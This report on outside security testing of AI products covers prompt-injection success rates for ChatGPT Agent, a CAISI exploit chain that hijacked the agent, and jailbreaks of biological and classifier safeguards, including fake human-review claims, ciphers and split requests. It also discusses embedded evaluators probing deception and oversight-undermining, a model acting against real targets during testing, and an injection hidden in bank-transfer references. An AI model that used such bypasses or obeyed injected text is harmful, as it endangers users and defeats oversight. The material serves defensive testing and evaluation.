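| Computer-generated examples, text browser | 99.5% | |
| Scenarios from red teaming, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Attempts to steal data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Attempts to steal data the agent must first fetch | 67% | 75% |

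The tests differ in several ways, so human testers inventing harder scenarios may not fully explain the drop from 99.5%. Still, anyone who saw only the first row would badly overestimate how well the model resists injections. In the last row, the injection worked a third of the time, and the older agent did better. These figures cover the model alone. OpenAI also added monitors that look for injections, had the agent ask before steps such as a purchase, restricted what its code could send over the network, and switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an injection could not steal data from it.

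For biological risk, OpenAI recruited 16 people from its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts. All had a PhD relevant to biosafety and had tested OpenAI's safeguards before. They made 179 submissions and considered 110 of them unsafe. Only 16 of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk threshold, and OpenAI either patched these or decided on review that the content was allowed.

The research organisation FAR.AI also spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the same safeguards. It found three vulnerabilities that each got past some but not all of the defences. FAR.AI concluded that the agent seemed more resistant than other models it had tested similarly. But the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent as it worked, which could make the monitor a single point of failure.

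### Two flaws that looked harmless

Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new conventional software vulnerabilities. At first CAISI thought they were useless to an attacker because of the product's other security measures.

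The team then got around those measures by also hijacking the AI agent with a prompt injection. The exploit chain worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

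Users have little protection against an attack that succeeds 50% of the time, since four independent attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who could put the same trap in front of many users would not need to try more than once on any of them.

A specialist could easily have missed this. A conventional penetration tester might have found the two software flaws, failed to exploit them and rated them as minor. A machine learning specialist might have hijacked the agent and reported only another prompt injection, when OpenAI already knew that some injections would work. CAISI's team had people with both kinds of expertise, so it could ask what a hijacked agent could do with the software flaws. It also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

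This complicates the earlier calculations of what a second tester adds, which count separate flaws. Suppose one firm has a 60% chance of finding the software half of a chain and another has a 60% chance of finding the AI half. They will find both halves in 36% of cases but report them separately, and neither firm will have reason to rate its half as critical. On the university network, a second tester corrected a severity rating by looking at the same flaw, but here somebody would have to read both reports and notice that the findings fit together. A client can keep its testers independent and still arrange this by asking one of them to read all the reports afterwards and look for combinations.

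OpenAI's own testers and the cybersecurity organisations apparently missed the chain, since it worked on the released product. That is good evidence for bringing in another party, but it does not show that CAISI was more skilful, because the earlier testers may have had a narrower scope or the product may have changed after they examined it. OpenAI does not mention whether CAISI retested the fix. Perplexity's first fix for Brave's attack on Comet was also quick, but it was incomplete.

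### Testing the safeguards one layer at a time

UK AISI started testing in May 2025, before the launch, and continued until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that each get a model's safeguards to allow many different harmful requests. The work went in rounds, with UK AISI attacking a prototype, OpenAI strengthening it, and UK AISI attacking again. The two teams met roughly once a week.

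According to the system card, UK AISI had found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing by the July launch, and OpenAI had patched them all. The first rounds were on an older model, o3, with an earlier version of the safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. So testing one product can reveal flaws in an unreleased one if they share safeguards.

Over the whole period, UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of the classifiers, the AI models that sort safe content from unsafe. Besides flaws that involved clever wording, UK AISI found configuration errors that let harmful content into or out of the product without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone would not have revealed these errors.

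ChatGPT Agent has several layers of defence against biological misuse. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier passes any conversation about biology to a second AI model, the monitor, which checks whether the text is safe to show. OpenAI also bans users who keep making dangerous requests. UK AISI had much more access than an attacker would. It could use versions of the model with some guardrails removed, have particular defences switched off, read the monitor's reasoning and consult OpenAI's internal policy on what to block. OpenAI also disabled account bans for UK AISI's testers.

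OpenAI's own measurements allow a rough estimate of how much time this saves. On difficult prompts from expert red teamers, the model failed to respond safely about 12% of the time. On another set of difficult examples, the monitor missed about 16% of the dangerous content. If these failures were independent, only one attempt in about 50 would get past both. Someone who could attack each layer separately would need about eight attempts for the model and six for the monitor. The real gain may be smaller, because a trick that gets past one layer can trigger another, or larger, because testers who can read the monitor's reasoning know why an attempt failed.

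However, such findings exaggerate what a stranger could do. OpenAI says malicious users would have found some of these failures much harder to discover. Towards the end of testing, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker along the way. OpenAI had tested its enforcement separately by sending two days of red-team traffic through the normal process. Every active tester was flagged for review, and staff banned them all.

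Bans are less of an obstacle to an attacker with many accounts, and a leak could reveal how the safeguards work. Even so, a client that wants to estimate the present risk from outsiders also needs a black box test.

OpenAI's choice of targets also affects what the tests can find. In one description of its outside testing, OpenAI says that it keeps the work open-ended and lets teams use their own methods. For the biological safeguards, however, the institutes used specific queries that OpenAI provided. Fixed queries make it easier to agree on whether an attack has succeeded, but they would also miss any kind of harm that OpenAI had not thought of.

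### Division of labour

We can learn little from UK AISI's work about whether CAISI missed anything, or the other way round, because the two teams were looking for different kinds of flaw. For the same reason, a combined estimate of the total would be meaningless. If we took 13 as the number of UK AISI's reports and assumed no overlap with CAISI's two vulnerabilities, Geer's version of the two-team formula would give 41 flaws. Even the best conventional security firm, hired for a second opinion on CAISI's work, could have missed the biological jailbreaks.

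The biological testing probably involved more repetition. The 16 experts, FAR.AI and UK AISI all attacked related safeguards, and CAISI had early access for the same purpose. OpenAI has not said how many of their findings overlapped, or reported any separate biological findings by CAISI. UK AISI found seven complete attacks and FAR.AI found three partial ones, but UK AISI also had more time, deeper access and earlier, weaker versions to attack.

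Anthropic's work with the same two institutes comes closer to a repeated test. Both examined several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day as OpenAI's account, credits most of the findings to "government red-teamers". It does not say which institute found which weakness, so readers cannot tell how much the second institute added.

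Some early classifiers let harmful text through if it included a false statement that a human had already reviewed it. Others missed requests that the testers had disguised with ciphers or split into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic responded to one universal jailbreak by restructuring its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, which is the kind of repair that Comet needed. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one by repeatedly revising it.

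Anthropic gave the institutes much the same access as OpenAI did, along with live scores from the classifiers. Testers can use these scores to see whether a change brought an attack closer to getting through, even when the classifier still blocks it. The teams were in contact daily during critical phases. Anthropic believes sustained work like this uncovers more complex flaws than a single evaluation. It sees bug bounties as a complement that brings in many varied reports, but it gives no numbers for either method.

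Such close contact can make testers think less independently, even if the company has no power over them. Anthropic gave the institutes a list of known vulnerabilities and documents explaining how the safeguards worked, so that they could go straight to the most promising areas. This saves weeks of work, but it can also lead the testers to miss the same vulnerabilities. To limit this problem, one institute could start without the documents and receive them halfway through.

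### Accounts written by the companies

Almost all public information about these tests comes from the companies whose systems the institutes tested. UK AISI's short post *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the in-depth access and refers readers to the two companies' websites for details. OpenAI's post is also the source for UK AISI's opinion that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger.

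The institutes can publish more than this. In a joint report from November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their methods and findings for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (US AISI was CAISI's earlier name.) Each institute ran its own tests, which together covered biology, cyber attacks, software development and the model's safeguards.

The central facts in the companies' accounts are probably accurate. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product, and CAISI could have contradicted a false description. The choice of examples is harder to trust, because a company would much rather write about a flaw it fixed in a day than one it argued over for three months, as Perplexity might have with LayerX. These posts are good evidence that outside experts can find serious flaws after a company's own testing, but they can't show how often this happens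 or how many reported flaws remain open.

A company can also leave a tester out, since the arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". UK AISI could still examine the model later, but it lost the chance to find problems that Anthropic could fix before launch.

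It is unclear why UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1. Only selected US organisations could use it, but that was also true of Mythos 5, which UK AISI did test. In July, during those earlier tests, Mythos 5 acted against real targets outside the test, and Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations, which might explain the decision. Whatever the reason, a tester that has just reported something embarrassing is in a weak position if the client can choose not to invite it back.

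### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting some outside assessors in their offices. Advocates argue that testing the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that an AI model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, and that much depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo Research was trying to become such an evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the argument also holds for ordinary security, because a tester who sees only a finished product cannot check who had access to it during development.

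Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced what the company calls employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff received company computers, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic does not pay METR and cannot veto its reports, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

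These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, although it did neither. The reviewers also had to rely entirely on Anthropic's internal report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on anything removed. In the published review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low but disagreed about one of the company's early warning thresholds, which METR thought the models might already have crossed.

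OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. It has six weeks, and OpenAI approves its staff and decides on any request to see more. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report.

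Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project involving six people over four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

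NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to its employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Von Arx thinks such conversations matter because employees tell assessors what they are missing. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

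Most of the new assessors examine how AI models behave, which is a different job from looking for security flaws in a product.

| Assessor | What it examines | Who publishes the results |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI at OpenAI, 2025 | Security of ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI |
| UK AISI at OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards against biological misuse | OpenAI |
| Both institutes at Anthropic, 2025 | Safeguards against jailbreaks | Anthropic |
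| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Risks from the models' behaviour and abilities | METR, with some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI, 2026 | Misbehaviour in a large training run that OpenAI's checks may have missed | Not stated in OpenAI's description of the work |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 | Whether models try to undermine oversight | Apollo Research, with some redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | Quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Transluce, with some redactions |
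| Goodfire at OpenAI, 2026 | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, some publication |

None of the four assessors at OpenAI is assigned the work that CAISI did on ChatGPT Agent. The closest is METR's provisional agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Even an independent report on whether the model deceives its developers does not cover whether a stranger can take over a customer's agent session.

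The consulting company Accenture will red-team models, test safeguards and assess model behaviour at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture's financial independence is harder to judge in a partnership of this size than METR's is under its unpaid arrangement, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

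Even METR's independence has critics. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. The criticism of METR's authority is fair, but it matters less for finding flaws, which mainly requires skill, access and permission to report the results.

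Access alone won't make the findings reliable either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. When only one outside assessor has access to a model, no other outsider can repeat its tests to check the results.

Each additional assessor also gives attackers another organisation to target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and systematically probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information got out, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. If each of five assessors had a 2% chance per year of a serious breach,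 and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one breach per year would be almost 10%. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the most sensitive material on its own computers. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this to some extent by giving assessors company devices.

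## Cobalt's records of commercial tests: what is found in AI applications and what gets fixed

Most companies that put an AI model into a product have it tested by a commercial firm rather than a government institute, and the results usually stay private. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, is unusual in publishing yearly totals from its tests.

Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* covers more than 16,500 tests of nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt anonymises its clients' data and passes it to the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, for analysis. Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI applications as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Clients had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of test.

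| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | More than 16,000 | More than 16,500 |
| Period | 2017 to early 2025 | Five years |
| High-risk share of AI findings | 32% | 32% |
| High-risk share of all findings | 13% | 12% |
| High-risk AI findings fixed | 21% | 38% |
| The same for APIs, through which programs exchange data | Over 75% | 77% |
| Typical time to fix a high-risk AI finding | 19 days | 36 days |

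### Comparing the two editions

Cobalt called these findings "serious" in 2025 and "high risk" in 2026, but both terms cover its top two severity levels, so the measures match. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) confirms this meaning of "serious" for the earlier edition.

The 2025 and 2026 editions cover overlapping periods. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) dates the firm's first AI tests to 2022, so the 2026 edition should include nearly all the AI tests in the 2025 edition. Much of the steadiness in the 32% figure may therefore come from counting the same findings twice, though Joe Brinkley, who directs research at the firm, argues in Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* that it proves the problem is more than a first-year effect.

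The overlap may also make the improvement in repairs look smaller than it was. Suppose the 2025 edition had 100 high-risk AI findings, 21 of them fixed, and the 2026 edition had the same 100 plus 100 new ones, with 77 of the 200 fixed. If clients fixed no more of the old findings between editions, they must have fixed 56 of the new ones.

The AI figures also rest on far fewer findings than one might expect from 16,500 tests. Brinkley reports that flaws in plugin design and model theft made up 0.5% of AI findings, and that half of these were severe. That requires at least two such findings, and so roughly 360 or more AI findings in total. The smallest total that fits all ten percentages he gives is 402. About 129 of those would be high risk, and allowing for chance alone in a sample of that size, the underlying fix rate could be anywhere between 30% and 47%.

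Brinkley sees the longer repair time as a good sign, because clients used to fix only the easy flaws and now attempt harder ones. That may be true, but the figure counts only fixed flaws, so it would tend to rise as the records got older, even if clients worked at the same speed. For example, a flaw that Cobalt reported in December 2024 and the client fixed 200 days later could not appear in the 2025 edition, but it could appear in the next one. A better measure for AI findings would be the half-life that Cobalt uses to compare clients, which it defines as the number of days it takes to fix half of all findings, with open findings included in the total.

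### A share of findings is not a rate per system

In Cobalt's tests of AI applications, 32% of findings were serious vulnerabilities. BetaNews' *Organizations fix under half of exploitable vulnerabilities* (2025) incorrectly reported that 32% of the tests had found serious vulnerabilities. The share of findings that are serious also doesn't show how many serious flaws an application has. If a tester reports nine flaws in a chatbot, three of them high risk, and 100 flaws in an old web shop, 12 of them high risk, the chatbot has the higher share, 33% against 12%, but the shop has four times as many high-risk flaws.

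The share also depends on what testers look for and which minor problems they write down. In 2024, SQL injection was the most common finding in Cobalt's AI tests, at 19%, and prompt injection made up about 12%. Prompt injection accounts for 38% in the data for the 2026 edition. The applications may have changed, but testers may also have started looking for it more often.

BreachLock, another testing firm, does publish a rate per system. It found prompt injection in 28% of the AI applications it tested, according to Security Magazine's *AI Applications Contain Security Vulnerabilities, According to Report* (2026). Since nearly every chatbot is open to prompt injection, this rate probably reflects what BreachLock's testers counted as a finding more than how many applications would obey an injected instruction. BreachLock found its highest concentration of severe flaws in cloud systems, not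 AI applications, although it counted only critical findings for that comparison.

Neither firm tests a random sample, because clients choose whether to buy a test, and those who buy an AI test may be unusually careful or worried. AI applications are also new, so more of their tests are probably first tests, while an older website's worst flaws may have been fixed after earlier tests. This could explain part of the gap between 32% and 12% even if AI applications were not inherently more dangerous.

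The severity ratings also come from Cobalt, and alarming results help it sell more tests. Cyentia can analyse the ratings independently, but it cannot tell from exported records whether each flaw deserved its rating. On the university network, professionals disagreed widely about how severe the same exposed directory was.

The gap in fix rates is harder to attribute to bias. Cobalt has the same interest in AI and API findings, yet clients fixed high-risk API findings twice as often as high-risk AI findings. Clients have had less time to fix some of the AI findings because they are more recent, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

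### What 455 professionals said about automated tools

In June 2026, Cobalt published a survey of 455 security professionals at organisations with more than 500 employees. Salivio (2026) reports in *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws* that 78% of security teams had seen automated scanners miss critical flaws. Support for fully automated testing had fallen from 29% to 9% in a year, and 47% preferred a mix of automated and human testing.

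The 78% is the share of teams that reported a miss, not the share of flaws that scanners missed. A team whose scanner missed one critical flaw in five years counts the same as a team whose scanner missed nearly everything. Teams also have to learn about a miss before they can report it, often from another tester, so those that test most thoroughly may report the most misses. The survey didn't ask the same question about human testers, so it can't show which kind of tester misses more. The experiments with known flaws are better evidence on that.

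News reports also disagree about what fell to 9%. Salivio describes it as support for full automation, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* describes it as the share of organisations relying entirely on automation. These are different measures, since a team can depend on a tool it dislikes.

Cobalt has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells tests led by people. Some of the respondents were its customers. On 23 July, less than a month after the survey came out, Cobalt (2026) announced an automated test in which its human testers direct an AI engine, the kind of mixture respondents said they wanted.

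An earlier survey had a more serious version of the same problem. For *PTaaS Ranked 4x More Effective Than Bug Bounties for Uncovering Complex Vulnerabilities* (2026), Cobalt asked its own testers which kind of testing works best on complex flaws. Penetration testing as a service (PTaaS), which Cobalt sells, came first with 58% of respondents, against 15% for public bug bounties.

### Why AI findings stay open

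Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, blames the low fix rate mainly on flaws inside the language models, which clients often can't repair themselves (press release, *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*). A company that rents its chatbot's model can't retrain it, but it can report the flaw to the supplier and wait, or limit what the model can access.

The second option is often available. In one case Cobalt describes, testers got a fraud-detection system to reveal personal data and the names of database tables. Part of the fix was to let the model read only the fields it needed, which the client could do without the supplier's help.

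Cobalt's figures also suggest that suppliers are not responsible for every finding that stays open. Its percentages for 2024 fit a total of 165 AI findings, including 32 SQL injections, which a client can usually fix completely in its own code. If the overall rates applied that year, about 53 findings were serious and 42 of those stayed open. Even if only half of the SQL injections were serious, at least five of them must have stayed open.

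Cobalt gives other reasons that have little to do with the technology. Companies hurry to release AI features, bring in their security staff late and then accept the risk. They may also lack people who can fix this kind of flaw.

A repair can also fail because it blocks only one wording. Another Cobalt client had a tool for analysing financial data that refused direct requests for restricted information, but the model went beyond its limits after the tester led it through a series of intermediate steps.

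Varying outputs also make the retest harder, and the number of attempts it needs depends on how often the attack worked before the repair. To bring the chance of passing an unrepaired flaw below 5%, a tester needs 14 straight failures if the attack worked 20% of the time, and 59 if it worked 5% of the time.

Even 14 failures wouldn't rule out a partial repair. If the repair had only cut the success rate from 20% to 10%, all 14 attempts would still fail 23% of the time. Each new wording also needs its own series of attempts.

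### Reports outrunning repairs

AI tools can now find flaws faster than people fix them, as recent work on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows. MCP is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect AI assistants to other software. The assistant connects to a program called an MCP server, which might let it read files, search a database or run commands.

In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, Matthews (2026) reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in such software. The firm's researchers first did their own research, then used an AI testing tool called Peter. Yuval Elbar, one of the researchers, said this stage took three days. By late November, developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still waiting for fixes.

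These numbers don't give a fix rate. Researchers often keep a flaw private until a fix is ready, so the public flaws are mostly fixed and the private ones mostly unfixed. It is also unclear how long ago the developers received the private reports. But Alt Security's co-founder, Noa Hen, said companies were receiving more reports than they could handle, which is consistent with what curl's maintainers experienced. She said the flaws came mainly from how developers had used MCP, not from the standard itself, so each developer has to make its own fixes.

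One of the five public flaws was in a server from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that lets AI assistants run commands in a customer's cloud account. Alt Security got past some of the server's authentication checks in a test account. Two other outside parties had already found different flaws in the same server. AWS (2026) credits Varonis Threat Labs with finding a way around the server's limits on reading files. In July, AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) described how the server could skip a customer's security policy if it failed to load properly at startup. OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws, credits an independent researcher with finding that flaw.

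Three outside testers found three different flaws in one product, which is some evidence for using several testers. But the lack of overlap is partly automatic, as with bounty payments, because AWS announces each flaw as new only once.

### Records from people who do not sell tests

*Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) describes a study in which researchers from Pennsylvania State University, the Université Montpellier and Dartmouth College sent automatically generated inputs to 273 open-source MCP servers. They verified 253 vulnerabilities in 118 of the servers (43%). They checked whether each tool kept to its own stated limits, for example by refusing to open files outside a certain folder. They did not confirm that an attacker could exploit every server in actual use.

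*Exposed by Design*, by the independent researcher Padilla (2026), reports a lower rate on live servers. It found 68 reportable vulnerabilities across 414 servers on the public internet, so at most 16% of the servers had one. The rate may be lower partly because the university researchers could watch the code as it ran, which is harder on a stranger's live server.

Measured severity depends heavily on the choice of sample, and few people add trivial flaws to public catalogues. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, collected 24 catalogued MCP flaws and found that 87.5% were critical or high, nearly three times Cobalt's share for AI applications. The researchers, who work at Visa and the security company Palo Alto Networks, warn that the sample is small and depends on what people choose to disclose.

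The best evidence on repairs from outside the testing industry comes from Tongji University, where Shi, Fu and colleagues examined 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers and judged the developers' responses generally slow and inadequate (*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, 2026). In one case, an attacker could make a tool for converting web pages fetch private pages from the server's own network. The developer added a filter for private addresses, but a user later pointed out that attackers could still get around it. Incomplete filters are thus a problem in ordinary code as well as in language models. None of these studies gives a fix rate for commercial AI applications, so there is no independent check on Cobalt's 38%.

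Some flaws in MCP servers will probably never be fixed. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that AI coding agents install abandoned servers that appear in their training data, including some with serious flaws.

Others may disappear or change before anyone can retest them. In Padilla's study, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they offered, and two in five had done so silently. Those that changed silently had three times the odds of a high-severity finding. A client that connects its chatbot to such a server could have a clean test report for tools the server no longer offers.

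## Payment-card and EU banking rules: when to test again and whether to change firms

An AI application can change within days of a test, so a client needs a way to decide when an old result is out of date. Card payments and EU banking already have detailed rules on repeat testing. A bank that offers customers an AI assistant has to follow these rules, even though they were not written for AI.

The assistant in this example runs on a rented model, answers questions using a store of help documents, looks up the customer's card transactions and can freeze a lost card.

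### The payment-card standard

PCI DSS is a private security standard for companies that handle card payments. Card brands and the banks that process payments for shops decide who has to comply. The current version, 4.0.1, is the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024).

A company needs penetration tests from both outside and inside its network at least every 12 months, and again after any significant upgrade or change to its infrastructure or applications. It must fix the exploitable flaws according to the risk it assigns to them, then repeat the testing to verify the fixes. Any barriers that separate card data from the rest of the network need their own test every year, or every six months if the company provides services to others.

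PCI DSS lets an employee do the penetration test if they are qualified and have "organizational independence", which in practice means they don't build or run the system. The quarterly external vulnerability scan is a much simpler job, but an outside vendor approved by the Council must do it.

The Council's guidance says that a test that finds nothing is "typically indicative of shortcomings of the penetration tester". That is too harsh for a small system that a good firm tested thoroughly last month, but it is a useful warning to anyone who treats the yearly test as something to pass.

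PCI DSS covers the bank's assistant only if the assistant handles card data or could affect the security of the systems that do. The bank might try to keep the assistant out of scope by showing the model only the last four digits of each card. Some customers will still type their full card number into the chat, so a tester should check whether it ends up in the chat logs or on the model supplier's computers.

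### DORA's two kinds of test

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. At least once a year, all but the smallest must test every system that supports a critical or important function. A firm's own staff may run these tests if the firm avoids conflicts of interest. The yearly test doesn't have to be a penetration test, since DORA also lists scans, code reviews and questionnaires as options.

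Authorities select some firms, mostly large ones, for a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, and can change the interval for a particular firm. This is red teaming on live systems, based on research into who would attack this bank and how. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) gives the procedure:

1. The bank chooses which critical functions to include. Its management body approves the scope, and then the authority does.
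2. An outside intelligence provider proposes attack scenarios, and the bank selects at least three.
3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks without the bank's defenders knowing. If they get stuck, the few employees who manage the test can help, for instance by giving them access to an internal network.
4. The defenders learn of the test, and both sides replay the attack together.
5. The bank sends the authority a repair plan with a root cause for every finding.

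Banks large enough to count as "significant" under EU law must always use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but they must use external testers for every third test. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal. A smaller bank that tests only every three years, the minimum, could go nine years between fully external tests.

| | PCI DSS penetration test | DORA yearly test | DORA threat-led test |
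|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 12 months, and after a significant change | 12 months | Three years, unless the authority changes it |
| Scope | Systems that handle card data | Systems behind critical or important functions | Functions the bank selects and the authority approves |
| Testers | Independent employees or outsiders | Independent employees or outsiders | Outsiders, or approved employees for two tests in three at smaller banks |
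| Checking repairs | Repeat of the penetration test | The bank's own checks | The bank's own checks, plus a repair plan for the authority |

A bank could meet all of DORA's requirements without anyone attacking its AI assistant. If the threat-led test covers payments, the testers might get in by phishing an employee and never use the assistant. The authority then issues an attestation, which confirms only that the test followed the rules.

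The bank can make sure the testers test the assistant by naming it in the scope document and giving them a target that involves it, such as getting another customer's transactions through the chat. The rules also let the bank base one scenario on a threat nobody has seen yet, which would suit an attack through an AI model.

If the assistant supports a critical function, DORA requires the bank's contract to make the model supplier cooperate with the test. If a test might harm the supplier's other customers, several banks that use the supplier can arrange a single pooled test. Pooled tests would be useful for AI models, since many banks are likely to rent them from the same few companies.

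### What counts as a significant change

PCI DSS lists changes that a company must consider, including new software or equipment among the systems that handle card data, major upgrades, changes in how card data flows, and changes to outside suppliers or their services. Version 4.0 required the company to treat all of these as significant, and CompliancePoint's *Understanding Significant Changes Under PCI DSS* still quotes that wording. Version 4.0.1 only requires the company to evaluate whether each one is significant.

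DORA's articles on testing contain no comparable list for banks. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, lists tests after larger changes, incidents and upgrades as requirements, but "larger" also requires judgement. For an AI assistant, the bank should ask whether a change could affect what a stranger can make the assistant do, or how much harm that would cause.

By that standard, a new model version is significant. It may resist attacks that worked on the old one and fall for others, so the measured success rates no longer apply. Retest results no longer apply either if the fix depended on the model's behaviour, for example because the old model had learned to ignore a certain kind of text. If the bank's own code prevents the assistant from opening another customer's account, it will still do so with a new model.

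The bank also has to know when the model changes. DORA requires suppliers of critical services to report developments that could materially affect their ability to deliver the service as agreed, but a supplier could reasonably think an improved model doesn't qualify. So the contract should give the bank a fixed model version and advance notice of its replacement.

An edited system prompt is harder to classify because it doesn't clearly match anything on the PCI DSS list. Most edits will be harmless, but small differences in wording can matter. Comet recognised a fake warning as fraudulent only after Trail of Bits corrected three spelling mistakes in it. An edit could also delete the sentence that fixed an earlier finding.

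Hiring a firm after every edit is not realistic. *Looking for the future*, part of the tl;dr sec newsletter's guide to buying security tests, gives an example of a company rule that allows one week of testing, for up to $15,000, for every version of an application. If the assistant changed every week, that could cost $780,000 a year. A better policy is to rerun a set of automated attacks after every edit and bring in human testers only if the edit changes what the assistant is allowed to do. A machine can try an attack about 300 times overnight, and if every attempt fails, that would show at 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is below 1%.

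A new tool is significant because it can make old findings worse. Suppose the bank accepted a prompt injection as a low risk because it only let an attacker freeze the customer's card. If the assistant can now also change the customer's phone number, the same injection could redirect the customer's login codes to the attacker. The original finding would still be accurate except for its severity rating.

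The risk from a new document source depends mainly on who can write to it. Adding a folder of help pages that only bank staff can edit is a minor change. Letting the assistant read the references on incoming bank transfers would be a much bigger one, because a stranger could send a customer one cent with an instruction in the reference, and the assistant would read it the next time the customer asked about recent payments. This change could easily fall outside the PCI DSS list, because the bank may not have installed any software or moved any card data.

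| Change | Significant? | Earlier results that expire | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Yes | Attack success rates, and retests of repairs that relied on the model | Limits enforced by ordinary code |
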